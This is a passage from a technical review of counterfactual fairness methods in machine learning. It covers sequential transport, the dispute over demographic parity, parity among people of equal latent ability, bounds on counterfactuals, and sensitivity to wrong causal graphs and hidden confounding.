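For sex, quantile matching did slightly worse than leaving out the attribute, possibly because sex had little effect on reported pain and the estimation errors outweighed the benefit. These figures are also somewhat biased towards the method, since the researchers had to calculate them from its own counterfactual estimates.

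None of the systems in this study clearly improved on choosing calls at random, which earned an average reward of about 57.0. Quantile matching averaged about 57.3 and the other systems up to 57.5, with standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 0.8 across repeated runs. Fairness seems to have lowered rewards only slightly here, but these results provide little evidence of how much it would lower them where good decisions matter more.

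### Generating text with exempted paths

Okanović and colleagues use fairadapt to control group differences in text written by language models. Suppose an analyst needs fictional job applicants to test an employment service and asks a model for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, job and salary. The analyst accepts differences between men and women that arise through education, but not direct effects of sex on employment or salary.

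Their system identifies the variables in the request and estimates their distribution in a population survey. It takes a causal graph from a library or has a language model propose one. The system then uses fairadapt to remove the forbidden effects from the survey data, draws a set of values for education, employment and salary from the adjusted data, and puts them in the prompt. The language model only has to write a story that contains these values, and the system prompts it again if any are missing or wrong.

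An analyst can also query the system in the opposite direction, for example by giving an applicant's age, education and salary and asking for the applicant's sex. The system again removes the forbidden effects from the population first, then draws a value that fits the given details. If it has removed all effects of sex on education, employment and salary, those three variables no longer influence the sex it draws for an applicant of a given age.

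They tested four language models with 4 to 31 billion parameters, using three American surveys and a synthetic population. When they removed all effects, the confidence interval for the remaining difference between groups included zero in all 20 comparisons. When they exempted education, a difference in salaries remained, as intended. This shows that the models reliably reproduce the values they are given, so fairness depends on the survey data and the causal graph and hardly at all on the model. The guarantee weakens when a user supplies some of the mediators, such as a real woman's education and job, because these may already reflect effects that the analyst wanted to remove.

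### Practical limits

Sequential transport replaces one large matching problem with several small ones, but each requires estimating a conditional distribution, which is difficult when a variable has many parents. Suppose we divide each parent into ten equal bands and compare people in the same bands. The 1,282 black students in the law school data would give an average of 128 people per combination of bands with one parent, 13 with two and about one with three. Weighting people by distance avoids sharp boundaries between bands, but there would still be too few similar people to compare.

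Fernandes Machado and colleagues also describe a faster version that calculates the distributions in advance on a grid. For a variable with d parents, a grid with k points per variable has k^(d+1) cells. At 15 points per variable, that is 225 cells for one parent and 759,375 for four. Another of their versions avoids the grid by ranking people with weights based on distance, but it still needs enough people with similar parent values.

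Quantile regression makes better use of small samples because it assumes a particular form for the relationship. If that form is wrong, the counterparts are wrong too, and Zhang and colleagues warn that the regression can produce values outside the possible range. More flexible methods, such as neural networks, reduce this risk but generally need more data.

Small groups make estimates least reliable at the extremes, because estimating the 99th percentile requires far more people than estimating a median. Yet disputes about treatment often involve applicants near the top or bottom. For the mediation method, there is a proof that the estimated counterparts approach the right ones as the sample grows, except at ranks too close to 0 or 1, which it doesn't cover. Errors also accumulate, because each step uses data from people who resemble the transported parents from earlier steps. If an applicant's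 transported grades are wrong, the method compares their test mark with those of the wrong people.

A discrete variable's value doesn't determine a person's exact rank within their group, so their counterpart's value can remain ambiguous however much data is available. Suppose 90% of group 0 and 70% of group 1 have no juvenile offences. A member of group 0 with none could have any rank from 0 to 90%. If that rank is below 70%, the counterpart also has no offences; otherwise the counterpart has at least one. Without further information, the probability that the counterpart has none is 7/9. A method that returns a single value must choose it by a rule or at random, and that choice affects everything that depends on juvenile offences.

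## Equal predictions for comparable people, and how this differs from demographic parity

Unlike sequential transport, demographic parity needs no causal graph and no estimates of conditional distributions. If counterfactual fairness were equivalent to demographic parity, there would be little reason to construct counterparts.

### The case for equivalence

*Counterfactual Fairness Is Basically Demographic Parity* (Rosenblatt and Witter, 2022) argues that the two criteria are nearly equivalent. It presents one theorem that every counterfactually fair predictor satisfies demographic parity, and another that a predictor satisfying demographic parity can be turned into a counterfactually fair one.

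A predictor that satisfies demographic parity can be converted into a counterfactually fair one by treating its output for each person as that person's background variable, then defining a new predictor that returns this variable unchanged. Parity ensures that the variable has the same distribution in every group, as a background variable should. Switching a person's group while holding the variable fixed doesn't change the new prediction, so the new predictor is counterfactually fair. It also gives everyone the same prediction as the original.

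Rosenblatt and Witter also compared six methods on the law school data, with four groups defined by race and gender. The methods included their versions of the level 1, 2 and 3 methods of Kusner and colleagues, and two simple conversions of an ordinary regression's predictions. One conversion standardises each prediction within the student's group and rescales it to the whole population's mean and spread. The other finds the student's rank within the group and returns the prediction at that rank in the whole population. A small p-value in the table is evidence that predictions differ between the groups.

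| Method | Error | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on everything | 0.881 | 3 × 10⁻¹⁷⁹ |
| Level 1 (protected attributes left out) | 0.933 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ |
| Level 2 (inferred knowledge) | 0.936 | 0.95 |
| Level 3 (residuals) | 0.908 | 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Standardised within group | 0.919 | 0.98 |
| Ranked within group | 0.921 | 0.998 |

The two conversions had lower errors than the level 2 method and needed no causal model. They also kept students within each group in the same order as the original regression. Among 40 randomly chosen black men, the three causal methods produced orders that were very different from the regression's and from one another. Rosenblatt and Witter found this troubling and proposed that a fair method should preserve the order within each group.

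### A score that satisfies parity and fails each person

Ricardo Silva, who co-developed the original criterion, replied in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations* (2024). He accepts that the criterion implies parity in some simple causal models but denies that parity implies the criterion.

A small example settles most of the dispute. Let the background variable U be uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, and let the only mediator be

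M = U in group 0

M = 1 − U in group 1.

M is then uniform between 0 and 1 in both groups, so a score equal to M satisfies demographic parity exactly. But a person in group 0 with M = 0.9 has U = 0.9 and would have had M = 0.1 in group 1. Switching groups changes the score for everyone except people with M = 0.5.

Rosenblatt and Witter's conversion would treat M itself as the background variable. This replaces the equation for group 1 with M = U, so the person at 0.9 stays at 0.9. The new model fits the data just as well, and the score is fair under it. The theorem is therefore correct, but it shows only that some causal model makes the score fair. Rosenblatt and Witter acknowledge that they choose the model after seeing the predictor. De Lara and colleagues' result about couplings is similar, since a suitable pairing of people can make any classifier with demographic parity look counterfactually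 fair.

Silva objects that including a background variable in a causal model makes a claim about how a person's features came about, so an analyst can't create one by renaming a prediction. If the equations with reversed ranks describe the world, the score is unfair whatever its output is called. Silva is therefore right that demographic parity does not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

Silva's counterexample uses normal distributions. A feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both groups, and ρ is the correlation between a person's value in one group and the value the same person would have in the other. For a person in group 0 with a value of 2, the counterfactual value has mean 2ρ and variance 1 − ρ², so ranks reverse if ρ = −1. Using the feature as a score satisfies demographic parity for any ρ, but it is counterfactually fair only if ρ = 1.

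Many textbook models implicitly set ρ to 1 by giving both groups the same additive background variable. In the admissions example, everyone's marks shift by the same amounts, so any linear score with equal averages in the two groups is also counterfactually fair. Without the assumption of a common shift, parity alone would not guarantee counterfactual fairness.

Silva also disputes the experiments. Leaving out only the protected attributes is fairness through unawareness, which Kusner and colleagues rejected. Their level 1 also leaves out everything those attributes affect. The level 3 predictions differ between groups, but this suggests that the additive model fits badly. Subtracting the average differences between groups does not remove any differences in the shape of their distributions.

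On the unstable order, Silva points out that first-year averages are hard to predict, so we should expect methods that use different information to rank students differently. He compared the ranks from an ordinary regression with the ranks of students' true first-year averages, for samples of 40 black students, and these also agreed poorly. It is therefore unclear why a fair predictor should reproduce the regression's order.

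Preserving order can also be incompatible with counterfactual fairness. In the example with reversed ranks, a score that rises with M in both groups cannot be counterfactually fair. A score equal to U is fair, but it ranks members of group 1 in the opposite order to M. Rosenblatt and Witter reach the same conclusion with an example of two people, one of whom is charming exactly when the other is not. Silva objects that the criterion was never meant to cover such dependence between people, but the example with reversed ranks does not rely on it.

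### When counterfactual fairness implies parity

The other direction holds under conditions that are easy to state. Start from the criterion for members of group a and average it over their features:

P(Ŷ = y | A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a'} = y | A = a).

The left side is the actual distribution of predictions in group a. The right side is the distribution of predictions these same people would have received in group a'. If the background variables have the same distribution in both groups, people moved from a to a' would have the same distribution of predictions as the people already there, so the right side equals P(Ŷ = y | A = a') and the equation becomes demographic parity.

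Bhadane and colleagues prove this for the Berkeley admissions data and show that it still holds if department choice and admission have hidden common causes. The six largest departments accepted 45% of men and 30% of women. Under the paper's assumptions, that gap is enough to show that the decisions violated the full criterion, without computing any counterfactuals. But passing the parity check proves little, as the reversed ranks show.

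The implication fails if the protected attribute shares a cause with something the score uses. In the earlier example with family history H, group membership A equals H and grades are 50 + 4A + 6H + U1. A score equal to grades minus 4A is counterfactually fair, because changing A alone doesn't change H or U1. Yet the score averages 50 in group 0 and 56 in group 1. Adding family history to the protected attributes would restore parity. Kusner and colleagues recommended protecting such causes, but Silva stresses that the definition never required it.

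The link between counterfactual fairness and demographic parity also fails when the criterion allows group differences to pass through some causal paths. If a university allows grades to affect its score and grades differ between groups, the score will normally differ too. Silva notes that path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness have no simple connection to demographic parity.

### Comparing people with the same latent ability

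A fairness criterion can compare people who are alike in some respect, which places it between parity for whole groups and equality for each person. Generali Lince and colleagues derive such a criterion from counterfactual fairness by changing what a counterfactual holds fixed.

In their model, a latent variable V, such as a student's ability, is independent of group membership. V, the group and random noise together produce the student's coursework, and the coursework affects the later grade. They assume that coursework and group together reveal V exactly. To find a student's counterfactual, they recover V, switch the group and draw new noise. The criterion then becomes

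P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a) = P(Ŷ ≤ y | V = v, A = a')

for every y and v and every pair of groups. In other words, demographic parity must hold among people with the same V.

This is because the calculation keeps only the student's ability, V. If a student with ability v is placed in group a', their coursework has the same distribution as that of actual members of a' with ability v. The prediction in the student's own group also uses new noise, so the calculation compares the two groups' predictions at ability v.

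This departs from the original definition, in which all background variables, including the noise, keep their values. If the noise is redrawn, even "switching" students to the group they already belong to could change their coursework and prediction. Generali Lince and colleagues acknowledge and defend this difference. They treat noise as outside disturbances, such as a distracting neighbour during homework, and want the criterion to average these out.

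Even with parity at every level of ability V, ranks can still reverse among people of equal ability. Suppose one feature reveals V and another equals V + e in group 0 and V − e in group 1, where the noise e is symmetric around zero. A score equal to the second feature satisfies this parity. But a member of group 0 with V = 0.5 and e = 0.4 scores 0.9, and would have scored 0.1 in group 1 with the same noise.

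How much protection a person gets depends on how much V captures. If V is the same for everyone, the criterion is demographic parity. If V and the group determine all the features, there is no noise to redraw, so the criterion is the same as the original one.

### Deriving the best score

Suppose we have the most accurate prediction for each student and want parity at each level of V while changing the predictions as little as possible, in average squared distance. We can treat each level separately.

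Fix V = v, and let F_a⁻¹(t) be the prediction at rank t among members of group a with that ability. All groups must end up with one common distribution of scores, so let q(t) be the score at rank t in it. The cheapest way to move a group's predictions to a given distribution is the quantile map, which keeps everyone's rank. If w_a is group a's share of the population, the total cost is

Σ_a w_a ∫ (F_a⁻¹(t) − q(t))² dt,

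where the integral runs over ranks from 0 to 1. At each rank, the value that minimises a weighted sum of squared distances is the weighted mean:

q(t) = Σ_a w_a F_a⁻¹(t).

Each F_a⁻¹ rises with t, so q does too and therefore describes a valid distribution. This distribution is the Wasserstein barycentre of the groups' distributions, which means it has the smallest weighted sum of squared Wasserstein distances to them. The squared Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest average squared movement that turns one into the other.

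The method ranks each student among members of the same group with the same V, then averages the groups' predictions at that rank to get the student's score. For example, suppose students of one ability level are split equally between two groups. Their original predictions are spread evenly from 40 to 60 in group 0 and from 50 to 90 in group 1.

| Student | Original prediction | Rank | Prediction at that rank in the other group | Fair score |
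|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group 0 | 55 | 75% | 80 | 67.5 |
| Group 1 | 80 | 75% | 55 | 67.5 |
| Group 1 | 55 | 12.5% | 42.5 | 48.75 |

Fair scores run from 45 to 75 in both groups. Two students with the same ability and original prediction of 55 now have fair scores almost 19 points apart, because 55 ranks high in group 0 and low in group 1. If group 0 made up 80% of the population, a student at group 0's 75th percentile would get 0.8·55 + 0.2·80 = 60, because the larger group has more weight.

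At rank t the two groups' predictions differ by 10 + 20t points, and with groups of equal size each student's prediction moves half that distance. The average squared change is 108.3, a root mean square of about 10.4 points. Generali Lince and colleagues measure a predictor's unfairness in the same way, as the mean squared distance its predictions must move to reach the barycentre, averaged over V. The extra squared error of the best fair score therefore equals the unfairness of the best unconstrained score.

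Noise still affects the fair score. In either group, a student whose neighbour spoiled the homework ranks lower among students of equal ability and gets a lower score. The criterion averages out such disturbances only in the comparison between groups.

Without V, the same calculation gives Wasserstein fair regression, which Evgenii Chzhen and colleagues introduced in 2020. It ranks each person within their whole group and averages the groups' predictions at that rank, which is the most accurate way to achieve ordinary demographic parity. Rosenblatt and Witter's rank conversion differs only in that it takes the prediction at that rank from the population's overall distribution of predictions. If the students in the worked example were the whole school rather than one ability level, Rosenblatt and Witter's method would give a student at the 75th percentile of either group 70, while Wasserstein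 fair regression would give 67.5.

### Estimating the score

The method is a form of post-processing. It adjusts an existing predictor's outputs without retraining the predictor or needing anyone's true outcome. This is useful when the predictor belongs to another company.

When V is continuous, no two people have exactly the same value, so Generali Lince and colleagues divide its range into L equal intervals and estimate each group's distribution of predictions within each interval. Mixing people of different ability in one interval causes an error that shrinks like 1/L, but using more intervals leaves fewer people in each, which causes an error that grows like √(L/n) for n people in total. Balancing the two errors gives L of roughly n^(1/3), apart from a logarithmic factor, and an unfairness that falls like n^(−1/3), so halving the unfairness takes about eight times as many people.

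The formula for L also uses a constant for how quickly the distributions of predictions change with V. With two groups and a constant of 1, it gives 7 intervals for 1,000 people and 14 for 8,000. The proof requires these changes to be gradual, because if predictions jumped between neighbouring values of V, no interval would be narrow enough.

They also prove that, under these assumptions, no method for estimating the best fair score can guarantee a mean squared error that shrinks faster than n^(−1/3). The proof uses populations in which predictions fall into two separate clusters, and the share of one group in each cluster rises and falls slightly many times as V increases. These variations are too small to detect reliably with data on n people, but missing them gives some people the wrong score. This lower bound applies to achieving fairness and accuracy together, since a constant score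 is perfectly fair and requires no data.

The rate is more informative than the guarantee. With two equal groups, predictions between −1 and 1 and the same constant of 1, the bound on unfairness for a million people is about 1.35, which rules nothing out because unfairness on this scale cannot exceed 1. In simulations, unfairness was below 0.00001 with about 2,000 people. The method remained reliable until the smaller group fell below about 5% of the population.

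An institution may prefer to accept some unfairness in return for accuracy. If it accepts a fraction α of the original amount, the best score is

√α · original prediction + (1 − √α) · fair score.

With α = 0.25, each student gets the midpoint of the two. The group 0 student with an original prediction of 55 gets 61.25, and the group 1 student at the same rank gets 73.75. The gap between them shrinks from 25 points to 12.5, which cuts the squared gap to a quarter. The extra squared error is 27.1, a quarter of the 108.3 added by full fairness. Each equal step towards fairness therefore adds more error than the one before.

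### Simulated and real students

The study's simulation reverses the ranks with some noise. V is uniform between 0 and 1, and the outcome is almost exactly V + e in one group and −V + e in the other, with e uniform between −0.5 and 0.5. The predictor's inputs are enough to recover both V and e.

| Method | Error | Unfairness given V |
|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 0.006 | 0.330 |
| Wasserstein fair regression | 0.495 | 0.083 |
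| Parity given V | 0.585 | 0.0005 |
| Prediction from V alone | 0.642 | 0 |

These figures follow from a direct calculation. The two groups' outcome distributions differ only by a shift of 1, so moving each group by 0.5 achieves ordinary parity. Someone with V = 0.9 and no noise (e = 0) then scores 0.4 in one group and −0.4 in the other. Parity given V removes V's contribution, leaving a score of e, which is 0 for this person in both groups. Predicting from V alone also discards e, which reduces accuracy without improving fairness.

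On the law school data, Generali Lince and colleagues compared black and white students and estimated V in three ways. The first used the level 2 causal model of Kusner and colleagues, in which V is the student's knowledge. The second used an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each student's data into a single number and approximately reconstructs the data from it. The third added a penalty to the autoencoder for differences between the groups in that number. All results in the table are relative to an unconstrained predictor, which scores 1 in every column.

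| Source of V | Method | Error | Unfairness given V | Violation of parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal model | V alone | 1.086 | 0.0015 | 0.0015 |
| | Wasserstein fair regression | 1.052 | 0.088 | 0.005 |
| | Parity given V | 1.054 | 0.009 | 0.0015 |
| Autoencoder | V alone | 1.003 | 0.40 | 0.69 |
| | Wasserstein fair regression | 1.024 | 16.6 | 0.007 |
| | Parity given V | 1.002 | 0.20 | 0.77 |
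| Autoencoder with penalty | V alone | 1.038 | 0.0003 | 0.009 |
| | Wasserstein fair regression | 1.024 | 0.43 | 0.004 |
| | Parity given V | 1.027 | 0.014 | 0.010 |

When V came from the causal model, parity given V had almost the same error as Wasserstein fair regression and about a tenth of its unfairness. It was also clearly more accurate than using V alone. But ordinary parity already removed 91% of the unfairness, so in these data the two criteria differ less in practice than one might expect from the reversed ranks.

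According to the paper's appendix, the estimate of V uses a student's grades, LSAT score, race, sex and first-year average, but the first-year average is the outcome to be predicted. A school could not compute this V for an applicant, and if the researchers computed it this way for the test students too, the reported errors are too low.

The plain autoencoder's results look accurate only because the method changed so little. Its V contained information about race, so comparing students with the same V left 77% of the parity violation in place. The 16.6 for Wasserstein fair regression is less dramatic than it seems, because the unconstrained predictor's unfairness given this V was only 0.0005. Penalising group differences in V fixed most of the problem. The pattern was similar in the data on crime in American communities, where the penalty reduced the remaining parity violation from 14.7%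 to 0.1% but raised the relative error from 1.106 to 1.324.

To test what is lost by redrawing the noise, the researchers measured how much switching race changed individual predictions, using an autoencoder from Zhou and colleagues that assigns each student a single exact counterfactual. The effect was 0.136 for the unconstrained predictor and 0.148 after adjusting for parity given V. The method from Zhou and colleagues reduced it to zero, with an error of 1.057 against 1.038. The autoencoder grouped students into tight clusters, which violates the assumption of continuous predictions and makes this a hard test for the parity adjustment. Even so, the result shows that predictions can match between groups at each level of V while individual students are no better protected than before.

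### What V may contain

The comparison is valid only if group membership does not affect V. Suppose the university in the admissions example uses school grades as V, mistaking them for ability. A score based on grades alone treats applicants with a grade of 54 equally in both groups, so it passes without any adjustment. Yet each applicant in group 0 would have had a grade 10 points higher in group 1. An audit using the same V would not detect this problem.

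Generali Lince and colleagues simulated this kind of error by mixing a biased feature into V. True unfairness rose in proportion to the biased feature's share before levelling off, and prediction error fell towards that of the unconstrained predictor. Adding random noise to V did much less harm, and unfairness stayed below 0.05. A rough measure of ability is therefore safer than a precise one influenced by group membership.

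The assumption that the features reveal V exactly is also hard to satisfy. If coursework equals ability plus luck, a good result may come from either, and nobody can separate the two from the coursework alone. The simulation avoids this problem because V is itself one of the features. In the law school data, V must be inferred from two or three imperfect measures.

The method also makes no allowance for allowed mediators. Generali Lince and colleagues describe V as business-necessary, in Plečko and Bareinboim's sense, but V is independent of group membership, so it cannot carry a group difference into the score. A university that accepts the 10-point difference in grades as legitimate would still have to remove it.

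To keep that difference, the university would have to compare applicants with the same grades, much as Bickel and his colleagues compared men and women within each Berkeley department. This is also parity among comparable people, but the comparison means something different because grades and departments depend on group membership. Bhadane and colleagues show that equal acceptance rates within departments are the right test for a version of counterfactual fairness that holds department fixed, provided department choice and admission do not share the kind of hidden cause Kruskal warned about.

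## What data cannot settle about the counterfactuals

A university could have perfect records of every applicant and still get their counterfactuals wrong. The records don't show what any individual's grades would have been in the other group, and they are consistent with more than one causal graph. They may also omit a common cause of group membership and grades, or leave out people who never applied. Real records also cover too few people to estimate every counterpart precisely.

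### Many pairings fit the same two groups

If an experiment could assign people to groups at random, it would reveal the distribution of grades in each group, but each person would still have grades in only one of them. De Lara and Ganassali compare this to a drug trial, which can show that a treatment works in general but not whether it would have cured a particular patient. They note that the statistician Philip Dawid considered counterfactual reasoning unscientific for this reason. They still think such reasoning is worth clarifying, because concepts such as fairness and harm depend on it.

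The data do set limits. Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman (2023), in *Conservative Inference for Counterfactuals*, work them out for a single variable. Let M(0) and M(1) be a person's grades in each group, with means μ0 and μ1 and standard deviations σ0 and σ1. The average squared effect of group membership is

E[(M(1) − M(0))²] = σ0² + σ1² + (μ1 − μ0)² − 2·Cov(M(0), M(1)).

The only unknown in the average squared effect is the covariance between a person's outcomes in the two groups. It is largest when everyone keeps their rank and smallest when the ranks reverse, so rank preservation gives the smallest average squared effect that fits the data. Balakrishnan and colleagues call it the conservative estimate for this reason. If grades are normal with means of 50 and 60 and a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, the average squared effect is between 100 and 200, which is a root-mean-square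 change of 10 to 14.1 points.

We can apply the same limits directly to the university's original and corrected admissions scores. The table gives the resulting root-mean-square difference between a person's actual and counterfactual scores, assuming that U1 and U2 are normal with standard deviations of 5.

| Score | Smallest difference | Largest difference |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 9.5 | 13.1 |
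| Corrected | 0 | 9.0 |

The corrected score is perfectly fair if people keep their ranks, but almost as unfair as the original seemed to be if the ranks reverse. Reporting the smallest effect is cautious in a drug trial but lenient in a fairness audit, because the smallest difference is zero for any score that satisfies demographic parity. The conservative estimate can therefore show that a score is unfair, but not that it is fair.

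For yes-or-no decisions with acceptance rates p0 and p1 in the two groups, the share of people who would get a different decision in the other group is at least |p0 − p1| and at most the smaller of p0 + p1 and 2 − p0 − p1. In the six largest Berkeley departments, which accepted 45% of men and 30% of women, this share is between 15% and 75%. If both groups have a 40% acceptance rate, the share is between 0% and 80%.

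An auditor can narrow the range by calculating it separately for people who share a feature that group membership does not affect. Suppose half the applicants are in an age band where both groups have a 70% acceptance rate, and the other half are in a band where both have a 10% rate. At most 60% of the first band and 20% of the second would get a different decision, so the limit for all applicants is 40%.

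Assuming that nobody would do worse in group 1 also helps. For a yes-or-no decision, it makes the share exactly p1 − p0. For grades, the assumption is not enough, because being in group 1 could raise everyone's grades a little, or raise some people's a lot and leave the others' unchanged.

### When people would keep their rank

Rank preservation is plausible if a mediator depends on a single background variable and group membership affects everyone in much the same way. For example, if a school marks all members of one group 10 points too high, their ranking within the group stays the same. The assumption is doubtful if something affects the mediator in only one group.

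Suppose grades in group 0 depend only on effort, while families in group 1 hire tutors of varying quality:

M1 = 50 + 5E in group 0

M1 = 60 + 3E + 4T in group 1,

where effort E and tutor quality T are independent standard normal variables. Grades have a standard deviation of 5 in both groups, exactly as before. But the correlation between a person's grades in the two groups, which Silva calls ρ, is now 0.6 instead of 1. The table shows what different values of ρ imply for an applicant in group 0 with grades of 54, if the two grades are jointly normal.

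| ρ | Average counterfactual grade | Range covering 95% of such applicants |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 64 |
| 0.9 | 63.6 | 59.3 to 67.9 |
| 0.6 | 62.4 | 54.6 to 70.2 |
| 0 | 60 | 50.2 to 69.8 |

All four rows fit the same data. If the university requires grades of at least 60, rank preservation implies that this applicant would certainly have qualified in group 1, while with the tutors the probability of qualifying is 73%. An auditor can report results for several values of ρ, but choosing a plausible range requires knowing what determines grades in each group.

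### Ranks in several dimensions

With several features, it is unclear what keeping one's rank means. De Lara and Ganassali compare three definitions: the optimal transport map, the map that moves one feature at a time, and a map that gives each person a position in a common reference distribution and preserves that position. All three are the same for one feature but generally differ when there are more.

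De Sousa Ribeiro, Santhirasekaram and Glocker (2025), in *Counterfactual Identifiability via Dynamic Optimal Transport*, aim to determine a unique counterfactual for variables with many dimensions, such as images. Dynamic optimal transport matches the distribution of the background variables to that of the features by moving points from one to the other over time, along the paths that require the least total kinetic energy. A neural network learns the velocity at each point. Running the flow backwards from the observed image recovers its background variables, and running it forwards from them with the new group produces the counterfactual.

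Under some smoothness conditions, there is exactly one such flow for each group, so the data determine the counterfactuals. But this result assumes that

- the causal graph is known;
- the background variables are independent of the variable's parents;
- there are as many background variables as dimensions in the image;
- the background variables have a chosen distribution, here a uniform one;
- the real mechanism is the one that moves points the least.

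The last assumption selects one pairing from the infinitely many that fit the data, and it cannot be tested with data. Changing the background distribution can also change the counterfactuals. De Lara and Ganassali's results on reference distributions suggest that such a flow suits a single multidimensional variable better than a set of mediators in which grades affect test marks.

Contrary to part of the main theorem, the counterfactual map is not always monotone. A map is monotone if, for any two people, multiplying their differences on each feature before and after the map and adding the products never gives a negative number. Suppose the features are (U1, 10·U2) in group 0 and (U1 + 0.9·U2, 0.9·U1 + U2) in group 1, with both background variables uniform between 0 and 1. Both maps from the background variables to the features are optimal, as the theorem requires. Two members of group 0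 at (0.2, 5) and (0.7, 3.5) have counterparts at (0.65, 0.68) and (1.015, 0.98). The second person differs from the first by (0.5, −1.5) before the map and (0.365, 0.3) after it, so the sum is 0.5·0.365 − 1.5·0.3, which is negative. The counterfactuals are still unique under the theorem's assumptions.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues tested the method on simulated ellipses, where the task was to reconstruct a whole ellipse from one of its points. Their method had an average error of 0.76%, compared with 2.30% for the same kind of flow without optimal transport and 607% for an earlier method. With two computing steps instead of 50, the error was 1.06% with optimal transport and 33.6% without it, so optimal transport mainly made the calculation more efficient here.

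De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues generated counterfactual chest X-rays by changing a patient's sex, race, age or disease status. A classifier that recognises race from X-rays performed almost as well on images with a changed race as on real ones. The difference was 0.05 percentage points, compared with 8.64 for an earlier method. This shows that the generated images have the features the classifier associates with the new race, but not that the same patients' X-rays would have looked like this. The researchers themselves warn that such checks do not establish causal validity.

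### Wrong arrows and uncertain graphs

Fernandes Machado and colleagues tested how a wrong causal graph affects sequential transport, using 500 simulated people with two features. Both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 in group 0 and between 1 and 2 in group 1, and neither affects the other. The true counterpart of a person at (0.5, 0.5) is at (1.5, 1.5) and has a score of 92.4%. Sequential transport with the correct graph gave a score of 92.5%, and adding a wrong arrow between the features, in either direction, hardly moved the counterpart.

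This is an easy test because the features are independent within each group, so a wrong arrow only adds noise. In the earlier simulation, where the features were related, reversing the arrow changed a person's score from 61.4% to 56.3%.

A missing arrow may be detectable. In the two-mediator example, if we leave out the arrow from M1 to M2, everyone in group 0 keeps the same mediator values. The counterparts' mediators then have a correlation of 0, while those of the real members of group 1 have a correlation of 0.6. An auditor who compares the two will notice the mistake. If we reverse the arrow, the counterparts match group 1 exactly, so this comparison cannot detect the error.

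An auditor who is unsure of the graph can repeat the audit with many graphs. In *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2025) resample the data, run a causal discovery algorithm on each sample, and list every graph compatible with its output. Their method lets the user require or forbid particular arrows. For each graph, it fits linear equations and calculates how many of a classifier's decisions would change if people belonged to the other group.

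The first test used 1,000 simulated people, two mediators and a classifier that combines many decision trees. The table shows the share of rejected people in group 0 whom the classifier would accept as members of group 1.

| Restrictions on the graph | Graphs | Average share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 327 | 0.210 | 0 to 0.678 |
| Group comes before both mediators | 109 | 0.595 | 0.503 to 0.712 |
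| Full causal order | 100 | 0.588 | 0.500 to 0.704 |
| No arrow from group to X1 | 209 | 0.003 | 0 to 0.048 |

Without restrictions, the data are compatible with almost any conclusion. Knowing that group membership comes first is enough to establish substantial unfairness, and specifying the order of the mediators adds little. But forbidding one arrow in the causal graph leads to the opposite conclusion, with even more apparent certainty. The last range does not overlap with the two above it, so a narrow range can miss the true value if the restriction behind it is false.

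On the COMPAS data, Valério and colleagues assumed that race, age and sex come before the other features. Changing defendants' race from white to black turned 26.5% of a logistic regression's predictions of no reoffending into predictions of reoffending, with a range of 24.5% to 29.1% across causal graphs. For the tree-based classifier, the figure rounded to 28.8% with every graph. These ranges reflect only disagreement between graphs and leave out other uncertainty, including sampling error, which would be more than one percentage point with 1,230 defendants in the test set.

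Without restrictions, the audit found no clear discrimination in the Adult data, but it found, with confidence, unfairness against women once sex had to come before variables such as occupation and marital status. The paper reports 29 different discovery outputs for this restricted version from only ten resamples, so at least one of these numbers must be wrong. The method also assumes no hidden common causes and no selection into the data.

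### Hidden common causes

As in the family history example, transport can overstate the effect of group membership on grades when the two have a common cause.

A sensitivity analysis can show how much this matters. Suppose a share s of the 10-point gap in grades comes from such common causes. An applicant from group 0 would then gain 10·(1 − s) points in grades, and the admissions score would rise by 9.5 − 7.5s points. If an auditor thinks common causes could explain up to half of the gap, the applicant with a 54 has a counterfactual grade between 59 and 64, and the effect on the score is between 5.75 and 9.5 points.

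Mediators can also share hidden causes that do not affect group membership. In the admissions example, family support that raises both grades and test marks makes it hard to separate direct from indirect effects. The applicant's full counterfactual is still 64 and 59, because the total shift in each mark depends only on the group averages. With non-linear equations, even the full counterfactual can change.

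Kilbertus, Ball and colleagues (2019), in *The Sensitivity of Counterfactual Fairness to Unmeasured Confounding*, measure how unmeasured confounding affects counterfactual fairness. They train a fair predictor on the assumption that the background variables are independent. They then fit a second causal model in which these variables are correlated, and test the predictor on the new counterfactuals. They look for the greatest unfairness that any correlation within a chosen limit can produce.

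On the law school data, unfairness rose quickly at small correlations, stayed fairly level between about 0.1 and 0.9, and rose again near 1. Kilbertus and colleagues suspect that a slightly wrong model caused the first rise and numerical problems caused the second. The pattern was similar in a survey of UK National Health Service staff, with three measures of satisfaction as mediators.

In both datasets, the fair predictor had a lower unfairness score than two ordinary predictors at every level of correlation tested. But the ordinary predictors' scores measure how far their predictions are from the fair predictor's, not how much those predictions would change if a person belonged to another group. The comparison therefore doesn't show that the fair predictor remains fairer when its causal model is wrong.

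*Causal Fairness under Unobserved Confounding* (Schröder, Frauen and Feuerriegel, 2023) gives bounds on average direct, indirect and spurious effects when group membership and the other variables may have hidden common causes. A spurious effect is a group difference that group membership does not cause. The user sets a parameter Γ, which limits how strongly a hidden cause may be related to group membership. Γ = 1 means there is no hidden common cause, while Γ = 2 allows a hidden cause to double or halve a person's odds of belonging to the group.

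For example, suppose the groups are equally large and 40% of group 1 have a degree. With Γ = 2, the share who would have a degree if everyone belonged to group 1 is between 30% and 55%. The bounds on a path-specific effect combine several such ranges.

The method can also train a neural network to keep the worst-case effects small. Schröder and colleagues compared it with an ordinary predictor and with one that is fair only if there are no hidden common causes. On simulated data with a hidden common cause of group and outcome, the average bounds over five runs were

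| Predictor | Direct effect | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.06 to 0.14 | −0.25 to −0.14 |
| Fair without hidden causes | 0.05 to 0.06 | −0.04 to −0.02 |
| Fair with hidden causes | 0.00 to 0.01 | −0.02 to −0.01 |

The direct effect for the second predictor varied considerably between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.05, so five runs are weak evidence that the third predictor is better. The bounds contained the true effects when Γ was large enough, but there is no way to tell from real data how large Γ must be.

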